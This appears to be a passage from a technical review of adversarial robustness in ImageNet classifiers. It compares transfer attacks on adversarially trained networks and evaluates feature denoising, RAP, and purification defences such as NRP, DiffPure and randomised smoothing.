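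Djilani and colleagues took their nine defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of mostly white-box attacks, and the ImageNet ranking uses a budget of 4/255. The table compares AutoAttack's success rate with those of attacks transferred from the standard WideResNet-50. In the table, "Three techniques" means momentum, resizing and translation averaging.

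| Target | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Momentum, 4/255 | Three techniques, 4/255 | Three techniques, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 18.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 17.3% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.8% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.9% |
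| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L mixed with Swin-L | 25.5% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 7.5% |

The networks that do best against AutoAttack mostly do best against transferred attacks too. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness and that heavy data augmentation is the best defence. But the pattern comes almost entirely from differences between training recipes. The three ResNets share a simple recipe. AutoAttack's success rate falls by almost eight points from the smallest to the largest, but transferred attacks do about equally well on all three at 4/255. The ConvNeXt and Swin networks share a recipe of heavy augmentation and extensive pretraining, and the larger ones also have no clear advantage against transferred attacks.

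Architecture could explain part of the pattern, since the source and the three most vulnerable targets are all ResNets. An attack from a robust ResNet, described below, gives a much smaller relative gap between the ResNet-18 and the Swin-L, which suggests that the standard source exaggerates the newer networks' advantage.

A network's white-box ranking can be a poor guide to its resistance to transferred examples, as the mixed network shows. This network combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one to keep more clean accuracy. It has the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine, but at 4/255 the momentum attack from a standard source fooled it more often than it fooled any other defended network. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its standard component shares weaknesses with the standard source. Tests of such a mixture should therefore include attacks from both standard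 and robust sources.

### Matching the source to the target

The low rates above are partly due to a poor choice of source model. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks at 4/255 using two WideResNet-101s as sources, one standard and one adversarially trained.

| Target | Momentum, standard source | Momentum, robust source | LGV, standard source | LGV, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
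| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% | 9.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Mixed network | 2.0% | 7.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

The momentum attack was 12 to 17 times as successful with the robust source against the three robust targets that don't include a standard network. Averaged over all attacks and defended targets, including query-based attacks, robust sources raised the success rate by about 6.5 points. They did worse against the standard ResNet-50, which is consistent with the advantage Jiang and Chen found for a standard source at this budget.

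LGV's results help show whether the source's robustness matters, because LGV's retraining destroyed it. Before the transfer attack began, ten networks retrained from the robust WideResNet-101 had 0% accuracy under white-box attack. Ten versions made by Ghost, which varies the strength of the skip connections without retraining, averaged 51.5%. From the robust source, Ghost fooled Swin-L on 8.2% of images, about as often as momentum did, while LGV fooled it on 1.6%. Against the standard ResNet-50, LGV did almost as well from the robust source as from the standard one. The source's architecture stayed the same throughout, so the robust source's advantage appears to depend on the robustness that retraining removed.

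Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured transfer among four adversarially trained networks with different architectures, using ten-step PGD at 4/255. The figures in brackets are normalised rates, calculated as transfer success divided by the success of white-box PGD on the target.

| Source | ResNet-50 target | ConvNeXt-B target | ViT-B target | Swin-B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2%, white-box | 1.4% (0.10) | 8.4% (0.20) | 3.6% (0.11) |
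| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (0.21) | 14.2%, white-box | 7.4% (0.18) | 5.0% (0.15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (0.23) | 1.6% (0.11) | 42.0%, white-box | 5.4% (0.17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (0.22) | 2.2% (0.15) | 13.6% (0.32) | 32.4%, white-box |

PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images on average over the twelve transferred pairs, and on 7.6% from the best source, Swin-B. The most successful pair was Swin-B to ViT-B, where

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{13.6}{42.0} \approx 0.32$$

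Attacks transferred between the robust Swin-B and ViT-B reach a third of white-box PGD's success rate, which is high for an attacker with no access to the target. This normalised rate is only about 0.01 for PGD transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to the robust one. The robust Swin-B and ViT-B came from the same 2022 paper on training transformers adversarially, so their similar training recipes may partly explain the high rate between them. The average normalised rate over the twelve pairs is 0.18.

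Of the two kinds of protection described earlier, a smaller gradient and a gradient that points in a different direction, the second depends on the source model. Against the robust ResNet-50, PGD succeeded 0.4% of the time with the standard source and 7.4% with the best robust source, still well below its white-box success rate of 32.2%.

The robust ResNet-50 and Swin-B withstood white-box PGD about equally well, but neither was an especially good source for attacking the other. ConvNeXt-B was the hardest network to fool, yet on average it was a better source than ResNet-50 or ViT-B. These results support using an adversarially trained source against an adversarially trained target, but they don't show that the two need to be equally robust. They also don't identify the best training budget for the source, because neither study varied that budget while holding the architecture and target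 fixed. A tester should use at least two robust sources with different architectures and report the higher success rate.

### Low rates or shared weaknesses?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes different networks sensitive to the same parts of an image. They labelled each pixel value +1 or −1 by the sign of the network's gradient, or 0 if the gradient was below a small threshold, and compared the resulting maps. The maps of robust networks resembled one another, while those of standard networks had almost no similarity to each other or to the robust ones. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients directly and also found that robust targets align better with robust sources than with standard ones, even across very different architectures.

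The direction of a perturbation matters, since perturbations with the same budget from a standard source rarely fooled the robust ResNet-50. The simpler explanation, that some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any perturbation moves them across it, is therefore not enough.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that specialised transfer attacks add little between robust networks at this budget. OPS averaged 5.9% over the same twelve pairs and PGD 5.8%, although OPS had been five times as successful as PGD between standard networks. This fits Jiang and Chen's explanation of random resizing, since averaging over many altered images removes noise from the gradient, and a robust source's gradient has little noise to begin with. At 16/255, however, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so a better attack algorithm helps when the budget is large.

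For a defender with one private network, the absolute success rate is the more useful figure if the attacker needs to alter one particular image, and 5.8% is low. The same rate is a much greater risk for a content filter, where the attacker may need only one of many images to get through. If each image had an independent 5.8% chance, an attacker with 20 images would have a 70% chance of at least one success. At the 0.4% rate from the standard source, the chance would be 8%.

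The attacker can also discard examples that fail on the source model. Examples made using Swin-B fooled Swin-B itself on 32.4% of images and ViT-B on 13.6%. At most 42% of the examples that worked on the source therefore also worked on the target, and the share is lower if some fooled only ViT-B. Papers on transfer would be more useful to defenders if they reported this share as well as the success rate over all images.

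Shared weaknesses matter most to an operator who relies on several defended networks to fail independently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that switching randomly between such networks may not stop an attacker who has a suitable public source model. At 4/255 this risk is still largely undemonstrated, since nearly all the examples computed with PGD on one robust network failed to fool the others. At 16/255, switching would offer much less protection.

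### Larger budgets and lost accuracy

Adversarial training covers only perturbations within its own budget. A robust network may still resist larger ones, but it is not specifically trained to. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues raised the attack budget from 4/255 to 16/255, PGD's average transfer rate rose more than sixfold. Transfer rates from standard source models rose by a similar proportion, but from a much lower starting point. The rate for the three techniques in the RobustBench table rose from 1.1% to 6.8% on Swin-L.

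An adversarially trained network still offers some protection at 16/255, since attacks computed on a standard source fail on most images. But a claim of robustness should include the training budget, and a tester should try at least one attack that exceeds that budget and is computed on a robust source.

Adversarially trained networks can lose accuracy on clean images, which matters even if nobody attacks them. The robust ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 62%, compared with 76% for a standard one, and the robust Swin-L has about 80%. The figures for the robust networks are estimates based on the RobustBench accuracies and AutoAttack success rates that Djilani and colleagues list. They assume that AutoAttack's rates count only images that the networks classified correctly beforehand.

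Djilani and colleagues argue that large networks trained with extensive data augmentation can now be highly robust without losing clean accuracy. The robust Swin-L, with 80% clean accuracy, is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also far larger and was extensively pretrained. A fair test of their argument would compare the robust Swin-L with a standard Swin-L that had the same pretraining.

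### An attack with a differently shaped budget

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, report much higher transfer rates among robust ImageNet networks. Their attack describes a perturbation as a sum of overlapping wave patterns, each with a location and a frequency, and limits a weighted total of the patterns' strengths. In terms of pixels, the limit is

$$\delta^\top M\,\delta \le \epsilon_M^2$$

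Here $M$ is a matrix that depends on the patterns and their weights. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where $M$ penalises change less. The attack otherwise resembles PGD. It takes 20 gradient steps, scales each step to fit the ellipsoid, and moves any perturbation that leaves the ellipsoid back to its surface.

The table gives the average success rate over pairs of different networks. The robust networks come from RobustBench, and some combine adversarial training with other defences. F-PGD is an earlier attack that manipulates frequencies in the image.

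| Attack | Standard networks, 4/255 | Robust networks, 4/255 | Robust networks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouni and colleagues' attack | 74.5% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| F-PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 39.7% |

The budgets in the headings apply directly only to AutoAttack and F-PGD. For their own attack, Kouni and colleagues chose an ellipsoid with the same volume as the set of images that the pixel limit allows. Matching the volumes doesn't limit the change to any one pixel to 4/255 or make the average change the same.

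If $M$ treats all directions alike, the ellipsoid is a sphere, and setting the volumes equal gives a radius of about $0.48\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. A perturbation of that length changes the pixels by a root mean square of 0.48ε, less than half the change made by a sign-based attack that uses its whole budget at every pixel. But the sphere also lets the attacker put the entire change into one pixel. In a colour channel with 50,176 values, that pixel could then change by far more than the full range from black to white.

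If half the sphere's axes become ten times longer and the other half ten times shorter, its volume stays the same, but an attack that uses only the long axes can make perturbations ten times as large. At a nominal 4/255, the root-mean-square change could reach about 19/255.

The published settings suggest that the real ellipsoid is very uneven. On ImageNet, the patterns have only two frequencies in each direction, one constant and one that alternates from each pixel to the next. Both are multiplied by a smooth window as wide as the image. Stripes a few pixels wide barely overlap with either, so the limit penalises them far less than broad shading or the finest checks. Kouni and colleagues report better visual quality than the baselines on sample images, but they use an automatic measure of structural similarity, which doesn't give the size of the pixel changes.

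Doubling the nominal budget raised AutoAttack's success rate against robust networks by almost 11 points, but raised that of the paper's own attack by only 0.1. The smaller budget may already have allowed the paper's attack to make such large changes that doubling it made almost no difference.

The paper also doesn't specify whether its success rates exclude images that the target already misclassified without an attack. They may include them, as AutoAttack's 30.9% is far above the 5.8% that Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured for PGD among robust networks. If the targets misclassified 25% of the images without an attack, the success rate on the rest would be about 8% for AutoAttack and 51% for the new attack, so these errors wouldn't explain the new attack's lead. However, AutoAttack is a weak baseline for transfer because it is designed to fool the network it runs on.

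The new attack may well exploit a weakness that robust networks share. To show that it does so within the usual budget, Kouni and colleagues would need to clip every perturbation to 4/255 and test again on images that all the networks classify correctly. They suggest training networks on perturbations from their ellipsoid instead of the usual ones, but leave that to future work.

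## Networks that denoise their internal features

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added blocks that smooth a network's feature maps and trained the network adversarially. Their design won a 2018 competition against unknown attackers by about ten points, but most of its resistance seems to come from the adversarial training.

### How a small perturbation becomes feature noise

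Xie and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 16/255 on a photograph of a digital clock, and a standard ResNet-50 then labelled it "space heater". In a feature map from the middle of the network, the strong responses were mostly on the informative parts of the picture before the attack, but afterwards they also appeared across areas that contained nothing relevant.

The budget limits the change to each pixel but not to the features. Each layer adds up many small changes from the layer before, so the disturbance can grow through the network until the false responses outweigh the true ones.

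Xie and colleagues use example pictures to show that their blocks make feature maps look cleaner, but they give no figure for how much noise the blocks remove. They note that feature noise is hard to compare between networks, because adding a block and retraining changes the size of all the features.

### The denoising block

At each location in a feature map, the network holds a list of numbers, one per channel. Call this list $v_i$ for location $i$. The block first replaces it with a weighted mean of the lists at every location in the map:

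$$\bar v_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{a(v_i)^\top b(v_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are learned linear transformations and $d$ is the number of channels. Locations with similar features get large weights even if they are far apart in the image, which is why this operation is called non-local means. Averaging over these locations reduces noise because real features tend to recur, while much of the noise differs from place to place.

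In this example, a feature map has four locations and two channels. The first channel responds to the object, which covers locations 1 to 3. The second responds to the background at location 4, but an attack has also produced a false response of 1 at location 3. For simplicity, $a$ and $b$ leave the features unchanged. The table shows how the block computes the new features for location 3.

| Location | Features | Similarity to location 3 | Weight | Share of total |
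|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, object | (2, 0) | 2.83 | 16.9 | 24% |
| 2, object | (2, 0) | 2.83 | 16.9 | 24% |
| 3, object, attacked | (2, 1) | 3.54 | 34.3 | 49% |
| 4, background | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 2.0 | 3% |

The weighted mean is (1.94, 0.52), which cuts the false response by almost half and hardly changes the true one. A plain average over the four locations would give (1.5, 0.5), which cuts the false response by about as much but also removes a quarter of the true one. Neither average would help if the attack produced the same false response at every object location.

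Smoothing can still erase useful detail, so the block adds its result to the original features instead of replacing them:

$$v_i' = v_i + W\bar v_i$$

$W$ is a 1×1 convolution, a learned matrix that mixes the channels at each location separately. It controls how much of the smoothed map to add. If $W$ left the channels unchanged, the output in the example would be (3.94, 1.52), and the false response would fall from 50% of the true one to 39%. The residual connection carries $v_i$ directly to the output.

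Removing the 1×1 convolution from the denoising blocks lowered accuracy under a ten-step white-box attack from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below that of the same network with no blocks. Without the residual connection, training failed.

Xie and colleagues also tried simpler filters, including the mean and median of each 3×3 neighbourhood. Their main network is a ResNet-152 with a non-local block at the end of each of its four stages.

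### Training and white-box results

Training uses the adversarial objective from the previous section, with a targeted attack in the inner step. For each batch, PGD takes 30 steps towards randomly chosen wrong labels, with a budget of 16/255, and the network trains only on the resulting images. This budget is four times that of the robust networks in the RobustBench tests. Training a ResNet-152 this way, even without the denoising blocks, took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

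The white-box attacks also aimed at random wrong labels, though any wrong answer counted against the network. At 16/255, the network with denoising blocks kept 55.7% accuracy after ten steps of PGD and 42.6% after 2,000. The best earlier result against ten steps was 27.9%, from a different architecture. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks, so these results don't depend on hiding the defence.

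A random target is a poor choice for an attacker who will accept any mistake. The target for a photograph of a terrier might be "bookcase", when another breed of terrier is much closer. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) tested the published networks with a strong untargeted attack at the same budget, 16/255. Accuracy fell to 7.5% with the blocks and 6.3% without them, a difference of 12 images out of the 1,000 tested. The attacked pictures seemed to contain parts of objects from other categories, and Qin, Martens and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for a white-box test. The 42.6% is still not a worst-case figure, and someone with the network's weights can fool it on most images.

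### Transferred attacks and the 2018 competition

For a black-box test, Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition and raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, twice the budget used in training. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly, a stricter test than the average accuracy that decided the 2017 ranking.

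| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| 2017 competition winner | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 43.1% |
| + four blocks with only the 1×1 convolution | 44.1% |
| + four non-local blocks, simpler weights | 46.2% |
| + four non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| + non-local blocks throughout | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner, which denoises the image instead of the features, classified about 20 of the 50,000 validation images correctly (0.04%). Without the two most damaging of the five attacks, it would have scored 13.4%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 reached 43.1% without any denoising.

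These attacks were probably poorly suited to the new networks. Some 2017 entrants used adversarially trained sources, but they are unlikely to have had one trained with 30 steps of PGD at 16/255. The 43.1% and 46.4% are therefore weak evidence of how well the new networks would resist an attacker who has downloaded a similar one.

The 2018 competition used the same scoring and budget of 32/255, with secret test images and 48 attacks that the defenders had not seen. The entry based on feature denoising kept 50.6% accuracy and the runner-up 40.8%. Of the more than 20 entries, all but these two scored below 10%. The winner was a single ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block.

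At least some of the attacks designed for that competition were strong. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes one that trains a network to produce the perturbations. This attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images against the leading 2017 defences and did better than the winning 2017 attack against every defence in the comparison.

The competition result is good evidence that the whole system resisted attacks its designers couldn't prepare for. We can't tell from it how much the denoising blocks contributed, because the entries also differed in architecture and training. Under a white-box attack of 100 PGD steps, the winner's accuracy was 40.4%, lower than the 45.5% of the ResNet-152 with only four denoising blocks.

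### What the blocks add

The fairest test of the blocks compares two ResNet-152s trained the same way, one with four non-local blocks and one without. All figures below come from Xie and colleagues.

| Test | Without blocks | With blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.3% | 65.3% | 3.0 |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps, 16/255 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 |
| White-box PGD, 2,000 steps, 16/255 | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |
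| Five 2017 attacks, 32/255 | 43.1% | 46.4% | 3.3 |

The blocks add about three points in every row, including the one with no attack, so much of their apparent contribution to robustness is better accuracy on clean images. Against the 2017 attacks, the network without blocks kept 69% of its clean accuracy and the one with blocks kept 71%. If the network with blocks had also kept 69%, its accuracy under attack would have been about 45.2%, so better clean accuracy accounts for about two of the 3.3 points.

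The blocks barely improve a network trained on ordinary photographs, raising its accuracy by only 0.17 points. They may instead help the network cope with adversarial training, which lowers the clean accuracy of the plain ResNet-152 by almost 17 points and that of the version with blocks by about 14.

Some of the gain against transferred attacks comes from having more layers. Adding blocks with only a 1×1 convolution and no smoothing raised accuracy from 43.1% to 44.1%. The non-local version with simpler weights has the same number of parameters and reached 46.2%, so smoothing seems to add about two points. Filters that average over a small neighbourhood gave 43.6% to 44.4%, about the same as the blocks without smoothing, although they did help against white-box attacks.

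These results might also change if the networks were trained again. Xie and colleagues repeated only the ordinary training of the plain ResNet-152, and its accuracy varied by about 0.1 points. Accuracy may vary more under adversarial training. The 6.4-point gain from adding blocks throughout the network is less likely to be due to chance, but there is no control network with the same number of extra layers and no smoothing.

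### Why RAP gained so little

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, designed an attack called RAP to reduce overfitting to the source. An ordinary attack may find an image that fools the source only because it sits on a narrow peak of the loss surface. In a slightly different network the peak may be somewhere else. RAP looks for a broad plateau instead:

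$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(\theta, x'+n, y)$$

At each step, the attacker finds the small change $n$ that most helps the source recover the right answer, then computes the gradient with $n$ added to the image. The final image doesn't include $n$. The version in the table below takes 400 steps and starts this search only after the first 100, because it slows the attack early on.

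The attacks used an ensemble of four standard networks as the source, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the 1,000 competition images. "Three techniques" again means momentum, resizing and translation averaging. The first two targets are adversarially trained ResNet-50s without denoising blocks, and the headings show the perturbation budgets used in training.

| Attack | ResNet-50, Euclidean length 0.5 | ResNet-50, 4/255 | Feature denoising, 16/255 |
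|---|---|---|---|
| Three techniques | 42.5% | 32.4% | 44.1% |
| + RAP | 59.5% | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Three techniques, rescaled copies | 56.6% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| + RAP | 70.3% | 36.6% | 45.7% |
| Three techniques, mixed copies | 62.1% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| + RAP | 73.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% |

The feature-denoising ResNet-152 looks easier to fool than the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, but these rates probably include images that the ResNet-152 gets wrong even without an attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) measured a clean accuracy of 64.3% for a feature-denoising network on 1,000 validation images. If the ResNet-152 has the same error rate here, the attacks would have fooled it on only about 13% to 16% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack.

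However, the competition images may be easier than the validation photographs. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 typically gets more than a third of clean validation photographs wrong, yet the one trained at 4/255 got only 32.4% of the competition images wrong, even under attack. If the feature-denoising network's clean error rate on these images were 25%, the corrected range would be 25% to 28%. The table therefore doesn't show which of these two defences is stronger.

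RAP raised the success rate by 12 to 17 points against the first network, by 1 to 2 points against the second, and by 1 point or less against the feature-denoising network. Qin, Fan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the last result. The network's denoising blocks may smooth its decision boundary, making it harder for the attack to cross, or an attack budget of 16/255 may be too small against a network trained at the same budget.

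To test the second idea, Qin, Fan and colleagues raised the attack budget to 20/255. RAP's gain over the three techniques grew from 0.3 to 2.4 points. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because they expect smoothing to hinder the attack most when the perturbation is small, so a larger budget should help under either one.

Adversarial training seems to explain the network's resistance better than the denoising blocks do. The blocks changed accuracy against transferred attacks by only about three points, and the network resisted most of those attacks without them. RAP also gained almost nothing against the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, which has no denoising blocks.

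The results on that ResNet-50 also show that the budget explanation is incomplete. The attack could change each pixel by up to four times the amount used in the network's training, yet RAP added at most about two points. Part of the reason may be that the source networks were all standard ones. Finding a broader plateau on a standard network's loss surface may not help much against a robust target that relies on different features.

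The obvious experiment is to run RAP on the ResNet-152 that had the same training at 16/255 but no denoising blocks. If RAP gains as little there, the blocks aren't the cause of the small gain. That network would also make a good source of adversarial examples for testing the version with blocks, because the two are closely matched in architecture and training. A real attacker could use it too, since its weights are public.

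### Feature denoising against later methods

Dong and colleagues compared eight ImageNet networks, including an undefended one, and found that the network with feature denoising was the most robust under white-box attack. They attribute its robustness to PGD training. Against attacks that query the target, two defences that randomise the input usually kept higher accuracy than the others.

The denoising blocks' modest advantage disappeared at a smaller budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues trained three ResNet-152s at 4/255 and attacked them at the same budget with a strong untargeted white-box attack. One of the three was trained with their own method, which penalises the network when its loss near a training image departs from a straight-line approximation.

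| Training at 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial training with denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% |

The first two networks differ by eight images out of 1,000, which is within sampling error. Changing the training method raised accuracy under attack by more than seven points, and the new method took much less computation, with two attack steps per update instead of 30.

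More recent robust networks can resist white-box attacks better. The network with denoising blocks was fooled on about 44% of the images it had classified correctly. In the RobustBench results described earlier, AutoAttack fooled the robust ResNet-50 at about the same rate, but the robust Swin-L on only 26%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and images differ, but the gap to Swin-L is large.

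The weighted mean in the denoising block is closely related to self-attention, the core operation in transformers, so many newer robust networks contain something similar. Self-attention doesn't seem to be the main source of their robustness, though. In white-box tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the robust ConvNeXt-B, which has no self-attention, was harder to fool than either transformer.

*First line of defense* (2024) tries to stop noise before it spreads through the network. It replaces the first layer with one that has more and larger filters and a step that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. It reports less noise in later feature maps and higher accuracy under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack than other architectures designed to be inherently robust. It would take a separate transfer test to show whether the layer also stops perturbations computed on another network.

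## Cleaning the image before classification

PGD computed on a standard ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255 fools that network on every image. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues put the purifier DiffPure in front of the network, the same attack succeeded on only 6.0% of images. When they instead computed the attack through a different purifier followed by the same ResNet-50, it succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6%. Neither attack used DiffPure, so a purifier's measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attacker expected a purifier.

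The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations, while the most elaborate ones partly regenerate the picture.

### Compression and rounding

JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) explain that this removes high-frequency components that matter less to human vision. Adversarial perturbations often contain a lot of fine detail, so compression can weaken them. But the classifier also uses some of the image's own fine detail. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, compressing clean images at a quality setting of 20% made ResNet-50 misclassify 10.6% of the pictures it classified correctly without compression.

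JPEG compression may offer little protection against transferred attacks while lowering clean accuracy. In the supplement to their paper, Naseer and colleagues tested it on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, using a transferred attack computed on the internal features of VGG-16 with a budget of 16/255. At 20% quality, JPEG lowered the network's clean accuracy from 79.7% to 68.8% and raised its accuracy under attack from 32.6% to only 35.5%. An image classifier might behave differently.

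Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few brightness levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, a perturbation of 4 steps pushes about 11% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 36 steps. The average change is still 4 steps. Rounding therefore makes fewer pixels change, but by larger amounts, and a linear unit like the one described in the first section would, on average, respond just as strongly.

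### Random resizing and padding

Random resizing and padding changes each image's size and position at random before classification. An attacker can't know which version the classifier will receive, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions may fail.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested how much randomness the defence needs. In one experiment, the defence placed a 330-pixel image in a 331-pixel frame, which leaves only four possible positions. One-step examples transferred well between these positions, although they still failed when the classifier was adversarially trained. Examples from iterated attacks transferred much less well between positions, because they overfit to one alignment of the image as well as to one network, as described earlier.

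The defence came second in the 2017 competition, but attackers soon adopted the same operation, the input diversity described earlier. Perturbations made this way are already optimised to work at many sizes and positions, so the defence is much less effective against them.

### A denoiser trained on the classifier's features

A denoising network is usually trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that such a network leaves a small amount of adversarial noise, which then grows inside the classifier as described in the previous section.

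The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) therefore learns to match what the classifier computes from the image. If $x$ is the clean image, $\hat x$ the denoised one and $f_l$ the output of the classifier's layer $l$, Kurakin and colleagues give the loss as

$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Training changes the denoiser but not the classifier. One version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and another compares the raw category scores. A third minimises the classifier's ordinary loss on the denoised image and is the only one of the three that needs labelled images.

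HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition on average accuracy, did badly against the strongest attacks there. The 2017 paper reports that HGD works after training on a small set of images, handles categories it hasn't seen, and can protect classifiers other than the one that guided its training.

### NRP and training without labels

The neural representation purifier (NRP), which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines a purifier with a form of adversarial training. Its training attack ignores categories altogether. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the internal features $F$ of a fixed VGG network:

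$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|F(x') - F(x)\|$$

The attack starts from a randomly perturbed image, because at the clean image the difference is zero and gives no direction to follow. NRP then learns to turn $x'$ back into $x$. Its loss has three parts:

- The feature loss compares the VGG features of the cleaned and original images. It has by far the largest weight, and training without it gave a weaker defence.
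- The pixel loss compares the two images directly and encourages smoothness.
- The adversarial loss comes from a critic network that tries to tell cleaned images from originals, which pushes the purifier to restore fine texture.

Many image-restoration networks add their input to their output, which makes it easy to preserve detail. NRP omits this shortcut because it could also carry the perturbation through.

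Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on 25,000 unlabelled photographs, using four GPUs for 28 hours. By their count, training took about a sixtieth of the GPU-hours needed for the feature-denoising ResNet-152 in the previous section. They report that an ensemble attack with translation averaging succeeded on 31.9% of images against NRP and on 82.6% against the best earlier defence.

Naseer and colleagues also tried a white-box attack at 16/255, which took ten PGD steps towards random wrong labels. For this test they added a random step before the purifier, NRP. They report 63.0% accuracy with this defence, against 55.7% for the feature-denoising network. However, they estimated the purifier's gradient with a method meant for operations that have no usable gradient. NRP is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could differentiate it directly and would probably do better. The random step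 also lowered clean accuracy to 73.5%, about five points below that of the undefended classifier.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. It learns this from real photographs with known amounts of noise added. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned such a model into DiffPure, a purifier that works in two stages.

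It first mixes the possibly attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $z$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z$$

The diffusion time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then runs its usual denoising steps from $t^*$ back to zero, and the classifier receives the result.

A common setting is to stop adding noise after 150 of the model's 1,000 noise levels, where $\alpha$ is about 0.79 on a widely used schedule. The image keeps 89% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 brightness steps. A perturbation of 4 steps shrinks to 3.6, so the noise hides it at any single pixel.

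The pattern as a whole is harder to hide. The linear unit from the first section has 150,528 weights of size 0.01. A perturbation of 4/255 that matches the signs of those weights would still shift the unit's response by about 21 after this scaling, while the noise would typically shift it by about 0.9. The outcome therefore depends on whether the denoising steps treat the pattern as noise or as part of the picture.

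Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The theorem doesn't give the speed at which this happens, or guarantee that the classifier will get any particular image right. Too much noise also erases the object. They bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one by

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s$$

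Here $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and the other two factors are constants. The last two terms limit the damage that purification itself can do. The first term stays the same however much noise DiffPure adds, so the bound doesn't show that purification removes the perturbation.

DiffPure is hard to attack directly because an ordinary gradient computation has to store every denoising step in memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which retraces the denoising path by solving a second equation, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, they report that DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet is up to 7.68 percentage points higher than that of adversarially trained networks.

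### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture instead of restoring it. The classifier usually has to train on noisy images for this to work well.

The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading category wins at least a share $p_1$ of all possible noisy copies, and no other category wins more than $p_2$. The answer then can't change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

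$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

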